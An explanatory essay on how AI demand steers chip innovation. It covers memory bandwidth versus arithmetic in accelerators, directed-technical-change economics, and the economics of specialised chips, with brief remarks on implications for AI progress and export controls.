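# How AI demand steers chip innovation, and what that means for AI safety

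## The parts of an AI chip and what limits them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical functions behind chatbots, image generators and most other modern AI. The most common kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as a chip for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). NVIDIA dominates the market. Its revenue in the three months to October 25, 2026 was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

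Part of that income goes back into research. NVIDIA's filing for the same quarter of 2025 lists research and development costs of $4.7 billion, up from $3.4 billion a year earlier. These figures cover only one company, but Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) also names AI demand as a driver of new work in chip fabrication, memory and the links between chips. If AI buyers pay for most chip research, which features they pay for may matter for AI safety.

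Chip design could affect AI safety in three ways. First, it could change the pace of AI progress. Developers train and run their models on these chips, so a feature that removes a bottleneck lets them do more for the same money. Second, chip features favour some kinds of AI, and some owners, over others. Faster memory makes long written reasoning cheaper, and a design that works best in racks of 72 chips suits companies that can afford racks. Third, chip design could affect how well government rules work. The United States restricts China's access to high-performance chips, and such a rule has to identify chips by a property officials can measure. If designers then focus on improving other properties, the rule may cover the wrong chips.

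### Inside the package

*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter in the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a TPU as a core for multiplying matrices attached to a stack of fast memory. That description fits most AI chips. A neural network consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Running the network means multiplying large grids of weights by the input. The chip's arithmetic units do the multiplying and adding. Engineers count each multiplication or addition as one floating-point operation (FLOP) and rate a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

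A chip's speed rating depends heavily on precision, the number of bits used to store each value, so a speed given without its precision means very little. NVIDIA lists its current chip, Rubin, at 33 trillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, 4,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers and, for training, 35,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers.

An AI chip has to store weights and intermediate results between calculations. A small amount fits in static memory (SRAM) on the processor itself, which is very fast but takes up room that arithmetic units could use. Most of the data is kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Google's TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM and 288 gigabytes of HBM, 750 times as much. Fetching data from farther away takes more energy as well as more time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts one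 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip.

Cerebras and Groq tried to keep everything in memory on the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that language models soon outgrew this on-chip memory, and both companies later had to add external memory. NVIDIA now combines the two approaches by offering racks of SRAM-based Groq chips to work alongside its HBM-based Rubin GPUs.

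Packaging joins these pieces. Processors and memory are made by very different processes, so they cannot share one piece of silicon. Manufacturers instead set them side by side on an interposer, a base that carries data between them faster and with less energy than a circuit board does. The result works much like one large chip. Outside the package, links called the interconnect carry data between chips and between racks. Data moves more slowly at each step outward. A Rubin chip can exchange 19.2 terabytes a second with its own memory, 3 with the other GPUs in its rack and 0.45 with the network outside.

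For decades, smaller transistors improved most parts of a chip more or less together, but that has largely stopped. According to Stanford University's review, the cost per transistor levelled off around 2012, and future gains are likely to come more from fitting hardware to particular applications than from general scaling. The choice of application therefore matters more than it did when every user got a faster chip every two years, whatever they used it for.

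### Training, prefill and decode

Training sets the weights. For weeks, software repeatedly runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model, measures the errors in its predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests.

Language model inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the user's input at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and must finish each token before starting the next. Ma and Patterson point out that prefill resembles training because both process many tokens in parallel. The two phases have quite different needs, and operators often run them on different servers.

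During decode the model refers back to every earlier token. To avoid repeating old work, the software stores two sets of intermediate results for each token, the keys and the values, in what engineers call the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token. By Patel and Singh's formula its size in bytes, with 16-bit numbers, is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

where the first 2 counts keys and values and the last is the two bytes that each number occupies. (A head is one of several parallel units through which a layer looks back at earlier tokens.) For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000, on top of 140 gigabytes of weights. Every user needs a separate cache. Model designers have responded by letting several heads share one set of keys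 and values, a change that Patel and Singh read as a concession to hardware. Influence between chips and models runs both ways.

Mixture-of-experts models and reasoning models have both raised the demands on memory. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large block of the network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token. This keeps the arithmetic per token modest, but all the experts must stay in memory, and in large models they are spread over many chips that must constantly exchange data. A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before its answer, which requires far more decoding and a bigger cache.

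Training and inference also overlap more than they used to. In reinforcement learning, now a standard late stage of training, the model generates attempts at a task, software scores them, and the scores guide the changes to the weights. Generating the attempts is decoding, which took up nearly 70% of the total time on average in the training runs that *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured. A chip that decodes faster therefore speeds up this stage of training too.

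### The roofline rule

Whether arithmetic or memory limits a task depends on its arithmetic intensity: the number of calculations it does for each byte it moves. The roofline rule turns this into a speed:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line slopes upward while bandwidth is the limit, then goes flat at the chip's peak arithmetic speed. It flattens where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. Engineers call tasks below that intensity memory-bound and tasks above it compute-bound.

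Decoding for a single user lies very far to the left of the corner. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the intensity is about one calculation per byte. Rubin's corner at that precision is 4,000 trillion divided by 19.2 trillion, or roughly 208, so a single user can use less than half a percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. For Llama 3 70B, reading the 140 gigabytes of weights takes Rubin about 7.3 milliseconds, while the calculations for one token take about 0.035 milliseconds. The chip can therefore produce at most about 137 tokens a second. Doubling its memory bandwidth would double that limit, but faster arithmetic would not raise it.

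Operators get round some of this by batching, which means decoding for many users at once so that one reading of the weights serves them all. *All About Rooflines* in How To Scale Your Model works out the gain. Multiplying a batch of B tokens by a grid of D × F weights takes 2BDF calculations and moves 2BD + 2DF + 2BF bytes at 16-bit precision, so the intensity is

BDF / (BD + DF + BF)

When the batch size B is much smaller than the matrix dimensions D and F, arithmetic intensity is roughly B. The older TPU v5e becomes limited by compute instead of memory bandwidth at a batch of about 240 tokens, and NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, does so at about 300. Prefill and training easily exceed these thresholds because they process thousands of tokens at once.

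Decode often cannot. Batching doesn't reduce the amount of key-value cache data read per user, because each cache belongs to one user and the chip must read all of them at every step. The caches also take up memory. For Llama 3 70B, a batch of 208 users with 4,000-token conversations would need more than 250 gigabytes of cache. Together with the weights, that exceeds the 288 gigabytes on a single Rubin chip. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per calculation in decode as in prefill. It adds that sparser models, which do less arithmetic for the weights they load, are making some prefill work memory-bound too.

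The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has widened. By Ma and Patterson's count, 64-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's chips became 80 times faster between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. *Compression Trinity* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the roofline model, whose corner has moved to the right. A task must now do more arithmetic per byte of data moved from memory to keep the arithmetic units busy.

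The rule also applies to links between chips, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. How To Scale Your Model describes two TPUs that split a multiplication and exchange partial results at 45 billion bytes a second. They need about 4,400 calculations per byte sent before arithmetic becomes the limit, compared with 240 per byte for each chip's own memory. The rule leaves out the delay before each message arrives. Ma and Patterson argue that this delay matters more than bandwidth during decode, because the messages between chips are small and frequent.

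### More chips, better chips and different chips

Spending by AI buyers can change how much computing the world has, how fast it improves, or the direction in which it develops. A company that buys twice as many Rubin chips gets twice the arithmetic, memory and links, which is a change in quantity because the proportions stay the same. Revenue figures such as NVIDIA's mostly track quantity, but they also reflect price.

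When chips improve at a higher rate, each new chip beats the last by more on every measure, so its owner doesn't have to trade one for another. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic became about 4 times faster and memory bandwidth increased by a factor of 5.7.

The direction of chip innovation changes when designers improve one aspect of a chip at the expense of another. The clearest case so far is Google's eighth generation of TPUs. Earlier generations roughly alternated between inference and training designs, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In April 2026, Google announced one of each together. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives their specifications. The last row of the table shows the corner of each chip's roofline, which is its peak compute divided by its memory bandwidth.

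| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Large-scale training | Inference and reasoning |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (trillion calculations per second) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| HBM bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| HBM capacity (gigabytes) | 216 | 288 |
| On-chip SRAM (megabytes) | 128 | 384 |
| Calculations per byte needed to reach peak | 1,930 | 1,174 |

The inference chip, the 8i, has a fifth less arithmetic capacity than the training chip, a third more bandwidth and three times the on-chip memory. In a group of 1,024 chips, a message between the two most distant chips can take 16 hops on the grid-like network Google uses for training, but at most seven on the 8i's network. Both chips can run training and inference, so the specialisation is partial. But Google chose these proportions with particular models in mind. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that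 the company sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the key-value caches of reasoning models. This is the vendor's own account of its motives, though the specifications fit it.

A new chip can improve in both memory and arithmetic and still involve a trade-off between them. Silicon area, electrical power and engineers' time are limited, so a design team that uses more of them for memory has less left for arithmetic. The chip then gains less arithmetic performance than it could have, but its specification sheet doesn't show the difference. Estimating that difference takes some theory of what designers would have built for different customers.

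## The economic theory of which technologies get invented

Directed technical change is the theory that expected profit affects which technologies companies invent, as well as how much they invent. It began with the British economist John Hicks, who wanted to explain why so many European inventions saved labour. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), Hicks pointed out that Europe's capital had grown faster than its workforce for centuries, which made workers expensive compared with machines. He argued that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", especially to inventions that use less of the input that has become expensive. By the same reasoning, a shortage of memory chips should lead companies to invent ways of using less memory.

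### Why a firm would care which cost it saves

By the 1960s many economists had rejected this argument. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to reduce their total costs, so even when wages rise, a dollar saved on machines is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) describes a related argument that a competitive firm hires workers until the last one adds only as much value as they cost. It buys machines on the same principle, so neither input is cheap or expensive relative to what it contributes.

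Salter was right about savings of equal size, but many inventions cut the use of an input by some proportion, so their value depends on how much the firm spends on that input. Suppose a firm spends $60 on labour and $40 on machines for each unit it makes. An invention that cuts labour use by 10% saves $6 per unit, and one that cuts machine use by 10% saves $4. If wages rise by half, the labour-saving invention saves $9 and the other still saves $4. The firm would like both, but if it can afford only one research project and the two cost the same, it should choose the one that saves labour.

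*A Microeconomic Approach to Induced Innovation* (Binswanger, 1974) turned this into a model by treating research as an investment with a price. In its example, plant breeders test many seed varieties and keep only the best. If the possible yield gains range evenly from 0 to 10%, one trial brings an average gain of 5%, the best of nine averages 9%, and the best of 99 averages 9.9%. A firm stops testing when another trial would cost more than it is likely to earn, which happens well before the gains run out. The return depends on the firm's total spending on each input over the life of the new plant, not just on the input's price, because an expensive input that the firm hardly uses offers little to save.

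In the same model, Hicks's conclusion can fail because most research saves several inputs at once. A new seed, for instance, is a capital good, but it mainly saves land and labour. When wages rise, every project that saves some labour becomes more worthwhile, including projects that mostly save capital. If the firm's research budget is unlimited, the mostly capital-saving projects may even grow the most. Chip research can also save more than one input. Storing numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 allows faster arithmetic and cuts the bytes the chip has to fetch by three quarters. A company might fund that research because memory is expensive or because it wants more arithmetic, and the research would look much the same either way.

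### Acemoglu's model

The modern version of the theory comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, asks what decides whether inventors work on technologies for one input or for another. Call the inputs Z and L. They produce output Y according to a function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [γ(A_Z × Z)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)(A_L × L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

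A_Z and A_L measure how productive technology makes each input, and γ is the weight buyers put on what Z produces. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

A technology *augments* Z if it raises A_Z, so that each unit of Z does the work of more units. It is *biased* towards Z if it makes an extra unit of Z more valuable relative to an extra unit of L. A technology can augment one input and be biased towards the other. For example, faster arithmetic units augment arithmetic, but on a chip already short of memory bandwidth they mostly make extra bandwidth more valuable, so they are biased towards memory.

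In the model, each machine works with only one of the inputs, and inventors compare the profits from selling machines for each input. Two forces determine which profits are larger.

The price effect favours the scarce input, because goods made with it sell for more. The relative price of the work that Z does is (A_Z × Z / A_L × L)^(−1/σ), which falls as that work becomes more plentiful. The market size effect favours the abundant input, because an invention for Z is worth more when there are more units of Z to use it. That adds a factor of Z/L. Multiplying the two gives the profitability of inventing for Z relative to L, leaving out constants:

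(A_Z/A_L)^(−1/σ) × (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Inventors move to the more profitable side. As they improve A_Z, the first term shrinks, and the advantage of working on Z shrinks with it. They stop moving when the expression is back at a constant level, which depends on how costly research is on each side. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for the technology ratio gives the long-run result:

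A_Z/A_L ∝ (Z/L)^(σ−1)

The sign of σ − 1 therefore decides everything. The table shows what happens when the supply of Z doubles relative to L.

| Change after Z/L doubles | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative profit from inventing for Z, at first | × 1.41 | × 0.5 |
| Technology ratio A_Z/A_L, in the long run | × 2 | × 0.71 |
| Relative value of an extra unit of Z, before new inventions | × 0.71 | × 0.25 |
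| Relative value of an extra unit of Z, after new inventions | × 1 | × 0.35 |

When the inputs are substitutes, the market size effect is stronger, and inventors concentrate on Z, which has become abundant. When they are complements, the price effect is stronger, and inventors turn to L, which is now scarce. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel out. In both columns the new inventions raise the relative value of Z by 41%. This includes the complements case, where the inventions augment L but are biased toward Z.

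The model also gives a rule that is easier to use because it doesn't require an estimate of σ. A 1% improvement in the technology for an input is worth about 1% of what buyers spend on that input. This is close to Binswanger's result about total costs, and it includes both Acemoglu's price effect and his market-size effect, since spending is price times quantity. It also answers Salter's objection, at least where inventors can expect proportional savings.

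*Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* (Hémous and Olsen, 2021) reviews both fields and concludes that there is growing evidence that real inventors behave this way.

### AI against other uses of computing

Economists do not appear to have published a directed technical change model of AI chips, so applying Acemoglu's model to them is new, and the application here is informal. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes hardware research, but the only result of that research is a change in the number of calculations a dollar buys. Doubling research spending speeds up the growth of that number by 4% to 100%, depending on a parameter that is not well known. This part of the model does not distinguish better memory from better arithmetic. *On the Basis of Brain* (Prytkova and Vannuccini, 2020) does consider different kinds of chip. It treats AI as a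 shock to the semiconductor industry and examines whether one new chip will serve most buyers or the market will split. However, it models how demand spreads across chips, not how companies divide their research money.

Here Z is the computing that AI companies use and L is the computing used for games, so A_Z and A_L measure how well chips suit each purpose. The AI boom began when people became willing to pay far more for what AI computing produces, which is a rise in γ in the model, rather than with a sudden abundance of Z, as in the table. The relative weight γ/(1−γ) enters the long-run technology ratio with the exponent σ, which is never negative, so higher demand for AI should draw research towards AI chips whether the two uses are substitutes or complements. If the relative weight quadruples, A_Z/A_L doubles at σ = 0.5 and rises 16-fold at σ = 2.

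Under the spending rule, NVIDIA's revenue for the quarter to October 2026 implies that a 1% improvement for data centers was worth roughly $1.1 billion, compared with about $80 million for the same improvement for all of the company's other customers. Some data centers run scientific simulations and other work besides AI, so the gap in incentives between AI and other uses is a little smaller than these figures imply.

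NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gives much the same explanation from the supply side. He listed "intense economic demand" among the things that set this period of chip design apart, at an event described in the Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush* (2026). Patent counts are also consistent with this explanation. Bernama's *New Anaqua Report Reveals Surge In AI Semiconductor Patent Filings* (2026) reports that AI-related chip patents grew 114% over five years, while chip patents overall grew 78%, though some of this may only mean that applicants now mention AI more often.

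More research for AI does not necessarily mean less for other users. AI companies benefited for years from graphics research that gamers had paid for, and AI spending may now be funding some research that benefits gamers. Other users lose out most clearly when a design has to give up something they need.

### Arithmetic against memory

The prediction is different inside an AI chip. Let Z be the money, power and space that designers give to memory, and L what they give to arithmetic. Then A_Z × Z is the chip's memory bandwidth and A_L × L is its arithmetic speed. Under the roofline rule, a task runs at the lower of two limits, one set by bandwidth and the other by arithmetic speed. The CES function takes this form at σ = 0, so for a given task on a given chip, extra arithmetic cannot make up for any missing bandwidth.

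Engineers can substitute arithmetic for memory more easily when they can change the software. A program can throw away intermediate results and recalculate them later, which takes more arithmetic but saves memory. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so one reading of the large model's weights can serve several tokens. These methods can use some spare arithmetic, but only a limited amount, so σ is probably above zero and well below 1, which makes arithmetic and memory complements.

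No one seems to have estimated this σ, and an estimate might not settle much, because estimates for a similar question vary widely with how computing is measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute between researchers' labour and the computing they use for research. The result is 2.58 using raw computing power, which would make them strong substitutes, but about zero using the number of frontier-scale experiments that the computing allows. For arithmetic and memory, how chips work is stronger evidence than a regression of that kind would be.

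If arithmetic and memory bandwidth are complements, companies should direct research at whichever is limiting the chip's performance. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth on NVIDIA's chips rose by a factor of 4.7 between 2012 and 2022. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, that would have made a 1% gain in bandwidth 4.7 times as valuable relative to a 1% gain in arithmetic. At σ = 2, bandwidth gains would have lost more than half their relative value, and it would have made sense to keep improving arithmetic. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth did grow faster than 16-bit arithmetic. In academia, *AI+HW 2035* (2026) also calls for a move from chips built around computation to chips built around memory and data.

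According to teaching material from the Stanford course MS&E 435, the most constrained layer of the AI supply chain can charge the most, and this bottleneck may shift from chips to memory, links or energy. Each shift would give researchers a new target. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) similarly propose that, across an economy, an industry's inventions depend on complementary inventions by its suppliers, so fast progress in a few sectors can be largely wasted if the others do not keep up.

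### Bottlenecks without prices

Engineers might work on bottlenecks even if prices gave them no reason to, as Rosenberg himself believed. Rosenberg argued that firms always have an incentive to cut costs, so this incentive can't explain why they work on one problem rather than another at a particular time. In Rosenberg's view, an imbalance between parts that have to work together focuses their attention. For example, in 1900 Frederick Taylor and colleagues exhibited a new steel for cutting tools that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the previous maximum for heavy cuts was about 20. Existing machine tools could not stand the strain or run fast enough, so manufacturers soon redesigned their frames, gears and controls.

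Ethiraj (2007), in *Allocation of inventive effort in complex product systems*, found the same pattern in personal computers. Ethiraj used reviews in technical journals to identify which component was holding PCs back at different times between 1981 and 1998, and found that companies then directed their research towards that component. Some of this research came from companies that made other components, particularly those that had already invested heavily in their own components. A maker of fast processors, for example, sells fewer of them if slow memory cancels out the benefit.

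For AI chips, Rosenberg's and Acemoglu's accounts mostly predict the same thing, that memory will get more attention when it lags behind. The accounts also fit together quite well. Whether a chip has an imbalance depends on whether its owner uses it for decoding or training, so AI buyers who pay for decoding help determine which imbalance engineers see. But if Rosenberg is right, the amount buyers pay matters less once engineers see the imbalance, because they would work on it anyway.

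### The innovation possibilities frontier and path dependence

Everything so far depends on what research can produce. In 1964 the economist Charles Kennedy represented this with an innovation possibilities frontier, a curve showing how much labour-saving progress a firm must give up to get more capital-saving progress. William Nordhaus criticised theories of this kind in 1973 for having no proper account of how firms do research. These theories also took existing knowledge as given, although current research changes what researchers can find later. Binswanger went further and recommended abandoning Kennedy's frontier, because it would stay fixed over time only under very restrictive conditions.

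Acemoglu kept the term but used it for the relationship between research effort and new technology, which allows past research to matter. Let δ, a number from 0 to 1, measure how far earlier progress on one input makes further progress on that same input easier. The long-run result becomes

A_Z/A_L ∝ (Z/L)^((σ−1)/(1−δσ))

At δ = 0 this is the earlier formula. At δ = 0.25 and σ = 2, doubling Z/L raises the technology ratio fourfold instead of twofold. If δ is above 0.5 at the same σ, the formula no longer applies because no mix is stable. Whichever side gets ahead becomes ever more profitable to work on, until all research goes to it. This path dependence explains why economists who model clean energy often find that a temporary subsidy can have lasting effects.

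Prytkova and Vannuccini describe how processors that carry out instructions one after another came to dominate computing. Programmers wrote software for them, and designers then improved them to run that software. Processors that handle many operations at once stayed in niches such as avionics until neural networks gave them a large market. Early choices can also matter within a company. At the Computer History Museum event, Google's Norm Jouppi said that the TPU programme had benefited from treating the system as a supercomputer from the beginning, and pointed to the company's long investment in optical networking.

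With complements, this kind of runaway cannot happen in the model, because if σ is below 1, δσ is also below 1 and there is always a stable mix. The further arithmetic gets ahead of memory, the more a memory improvement is worth, and that eventually outweighs the advantage of experience with arithmetic. Lock-in is therefore much more likely between rival designs than between the parts of one design. For a company choosing a processor, a GPU and some quite different kind of chip are close substitutes, and the GPU has decades of software and research behind it.

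### How well the model fits the chip industry

In Acemoglu's model, anyone can take up research on either side, but very few companies make high-bandwidth memory. The Korean outlet Digital Today reports that the gains from it are going to two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung. A company that earns high profits from a shortage has some reason to prolong it. It can also respond by making more of what it already sells. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes memory manufacturers shifting production towards AI products, which increases the supply of AI memory but doesn't necessarily improve the technology. However, Ethiraj's result implies that NVIDIA and Google have a reason to work on memory themselves, so the memory makers cannot hold back progress entirely.

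Time is a bigger difficulty, because the model compares one long-run balance with another, whereas a chip takes years to design and its buyers' needs may change in the meantime. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) points out that each generation of AI hardware has features that suit the leading models of its day. Designers therefore have to respond to the demand they expect, and they can be badly wrong. Dally recalled that in the 1990s many supercomputing startups counted on markets that never fully appeared. A chip that seems to contradict the theory may be the product of an old forecast. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it becomes weak if defenders use it for every chip that doesn't fit.

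The theory fits Google reasonably well, even though Google designs chips for its own use. Google has no market price for faster TPU memory, but its engineers can work out what slow memory costs the company in extra chips and electricity. Google also keeps the whole benefit of an improvement, while a company that sells chips has to share it with customers. Google's chips are broadly similar to NVIDIA's, which would be surprising if market prices were essential. Dally and Jouppi agreed that AI work pushes designers towards large amounts of matrix arithmetic, high memory bandwidth and fast links, though Dally added that real differences remain in number formats, networking and the ways chips skip unnecessary calculations.

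Physical limits affect what research achieves more than they affect how much effort goes into it. Suppose memory research becomes harder, so that each dollar brings a quarter of the improvement it used to, while arithmetic research stays the same. At σ = 0.5, companies end up doubling their spending on memory research relative to arithmetic, but memory technology still falls to half its former level relative to arithmetic. At σ = 2, they would cut the relative spending to a quarter. Memory can therefore improve slowly even when companies are working hard on it. Some limits are absolute. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that methods for storing the key-value cache in fewer bits are already close to the Shannon limit, the theoretical bound on how far data can be compressed for a given error. Once they reach it, more money will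 not help, and researchers will have to save memory in some other way.

### What would count against the theory

A theory that allows for decisions based on old forecasts and for difficult physics problems could explain almost any outcome, so it is testable only if it rules out some observations. The best observations for testing it are measures of research effort (spending, engineers, papers and patents), because the performance of finished chips also depends on how hard each problem was.

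It would be evidence against the theory if AI buyers' share of chip spending rose for longer than it takes to design a chip, but the share of research devoted to their needs did not rise with it. It would also be evidence against the theory if, over a long period, buyers spent a growing share of their money on memory while companies kept shifting research towards arithmetic. A limit like Shannon's could reconcile this second case with the theory only if it blocked every promising way to improve memory.

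Memory prices can help distinguish Acemoglu's explanation from Rosenberg's, because they rise and fall a good deal while the technical gap between arithmetic and memory changes slowly. If companies work less on the gap when they expect memory to stay cheap, and more when they expect shortages, money is steering them. If the work continues at much the same rate either way, engineers are probably responding to the gap itself. It would also help to know when the work began. If a memory technology was already well advanced before AI companies had much to spend, something other than AI demand set its direction, even if AI money later paid for the factories.

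## When a use of computing earns its own chips

A company that designs a chip for one use has to recover the design cost from sales for that use. That cost is much the same whether the company makes a thousand chips or a million. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) estimates it at about $80 million for a specialised chip on the most advanced manufacturing process of 2018, and about $30 million on an older process. A design cost of $30 million adds $3,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 10,000 of them, but $30 if it makes a million.

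The chip also competes with processors that keep getting better. A central processing unit (CPU) can run almost any program, so its makers sell it to nearly everyone and can afford to keep releasing faster ones. For decades, a company that spent millions on a special design could expect ordinary CPUs to overtake that design within a few years.

Some computations gain much more from specialised chips than others. The gain is larger when many calculations can run at once, recur predictably, need few trips to memory and can be done at low precision. Training a neural network has all of these properties. Decoding needs constant trips to memory, so a chip for decoding has to get its advantage from better memory.

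### The break-even speed-up

Thompson and Spanuth's model compares two ways of spending the same money. A buyer can get one specialised chip with constant performance P_s and use it for T years, or buy a series of general processors over those T years. The first general processor has performance P_u, and performance then grows at a continuous rate r. (If processors improve 48% a year, r is ln 1.48, or about 0.39.) Adding up performance over time gives the total work from each:

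specialised: P_s × T

general: P_u × (e^(rT) − 1)/r

The specialised chip is the better purchase if it does at least as much work. Dividing both totals by P_u × T gives the break-even speed-up:

P_s/P_u = (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

The right-hand side is the average performance of the general processors over the period, relative to the first of those processors. It grows with T, so a specialised chip that costs more needs a larger initial performance advantage.

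A 2018 working paper of the same title by Thompson and Spanuth derives T from costs. Each specialised chip costs c to make, plus its share of the fixed cost F, which the company spreads over N chips. A general processor costs about 2c, because its share of fixed costs roughly equals its manufacturing cost. If buyers keep each general processor for m years and sellers charge the same markup on both kinds of chip, then

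T = m × (c + F/N)/(2c)

The working paper uses $50 for c, $30 million for F and four years for m. In a run of a million, the specialised chip costs $80 and the general processor $100, so T is 3.2 years. General processors that improve 48% a year average twice their starting performance over that time, so the specialised chip has to be twice as fast to break even. The table gives the number of chips needed in other cases.

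| Speed-up from specialising | General processors improve 48% a year | General processors improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |

The two rates are US government estimates of how fast CPU performance per dollar grew in 2000–2004 and 2008–2013. For a use with a market of about 80,000 chips, the speed-up needed to justify its own chips fell from 100-fold to twofold between those periods.

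These figures leave out the cost of rewriting software for the new chip. At the working paper's estimate of $11 a line, a 100,000-line program adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, and one the size of Microsoft Office adds about $500 million. A company that has paid to rewrite its software is less likely to switch back.

The lowest thresholds depend on an unrealistic assumption about how long a chip stays in use. In a run of 15,000, each specialised chip costs $2,050, as much as 20.5 general processors, so in the model its owner uses it for 82 years. AI work divides easily among many chips, so a buyer could instead spend the $2,050 on 20 general processors at once. If both kinds of chip then serve for four years, the break-even speed-up is the ratio of their prices. On the same inputs, a chip with a twofold speed-up would need a run of 200,000 to break even, and one with a 100-fold speed-up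 would need about 3,000, however fast general processors improve.

In this version, how fast general processors improve matters mainly while engineers are still developing the specialised chip. In the 15 months Google took to develop its first TPU, general processors would have improved by 63% at the faster rate and 10% at the slower one.

Google built the TPU because of a calculation of this kind. In 2013 the company estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data center capacity to run the neural networks. Outside experts put the TPU's fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars, and Google decided that it would save more than the chip cost by building fewer data centers.

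### How sales pay for better chips

CPUs are a standard example of a general purpose technology. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in 1992 for products that many industries can use and that keep improving for decades. CPU sales pay for research and factories, which lead to better CPUs. These attract new buyers, whose money funds more research and factories. Intel spent $183 billion on both in the decade to 2017. In Acemoglu's terms, this cycle is the market size effect reinforced by path dependence.

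Some general-purpose technologies become specialized. Around 1917, a sewing machine with a built-in electric motor cost $35, so Hamilton Beach sold a separate home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances in turn. Motors did not improve fast enough for one design to suit both a small fan and a blender, and manufacturers eventually built a different motor into each appliance.

The cycle can also run backwards. When CPUs improve slowly, people replace them less often, and some buyers switch to specialised chips. CPU makers then have less money for research, which gives more buyers a reason to switch. Thompson and Spanuth describe uses with their own chips as being in a "fast lane", and the rest as being in a "slow lane" of CPUs that improve more and more slowly.

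Databases benefit less from chip progress because their work is poorly suited to specialised chips. For example, if two people each try to withdraw $100 from an account that holds $125, a chip that handles both requests in parallel may approve both. Climate modellers could benefit from a specialised chip, but there are too few of them to pay for one. Other users would be numerous enough together but cannot easily pool their orders. Cloud companies can help these users by buying specialised chips and renting out time on them.

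The slow lane may improve faster than this account implies, because AI spending also pays for CPUs. AI agents run ordinary programs as well as neural networks, so they need CPUs too. Vahdat reports that Google doubled the number of CPUs per server for the TPU 8i and switched to a CPU of its own design. Amazon also designs its own CPU, the Graviton.

### Money for factories

Thompson and Spanuth also argued that the money for new factories was running short. A factory for the newest chips cost about $7 billion in 2017. Fixed costs had been growing 13% a year, while chip sales had been growing only 5%. Many manufacturers dropped out, which left more sales for the others. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16.

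If these trends continued, the annual cost of building one new factory per generation would equal the industry's annual leading-edge revenue in 2026 with no further growth in sales, or in 2032 with sales still growing at 5%. Thompson and Spanuth argued that manufacturers would have to slow down before then.

These dates are hard to derive from the working paper's inputs. According to the paper, developing a new generation costs about as much as the factory, so the two together come to $7 billion a year if a generation lasts two years. Leading-edge revenue was at most about $103 billion. Growing at 13% a year, costs would take 22 years to reach that level even if sales stayed flat, so the calculation probably includes other costs.

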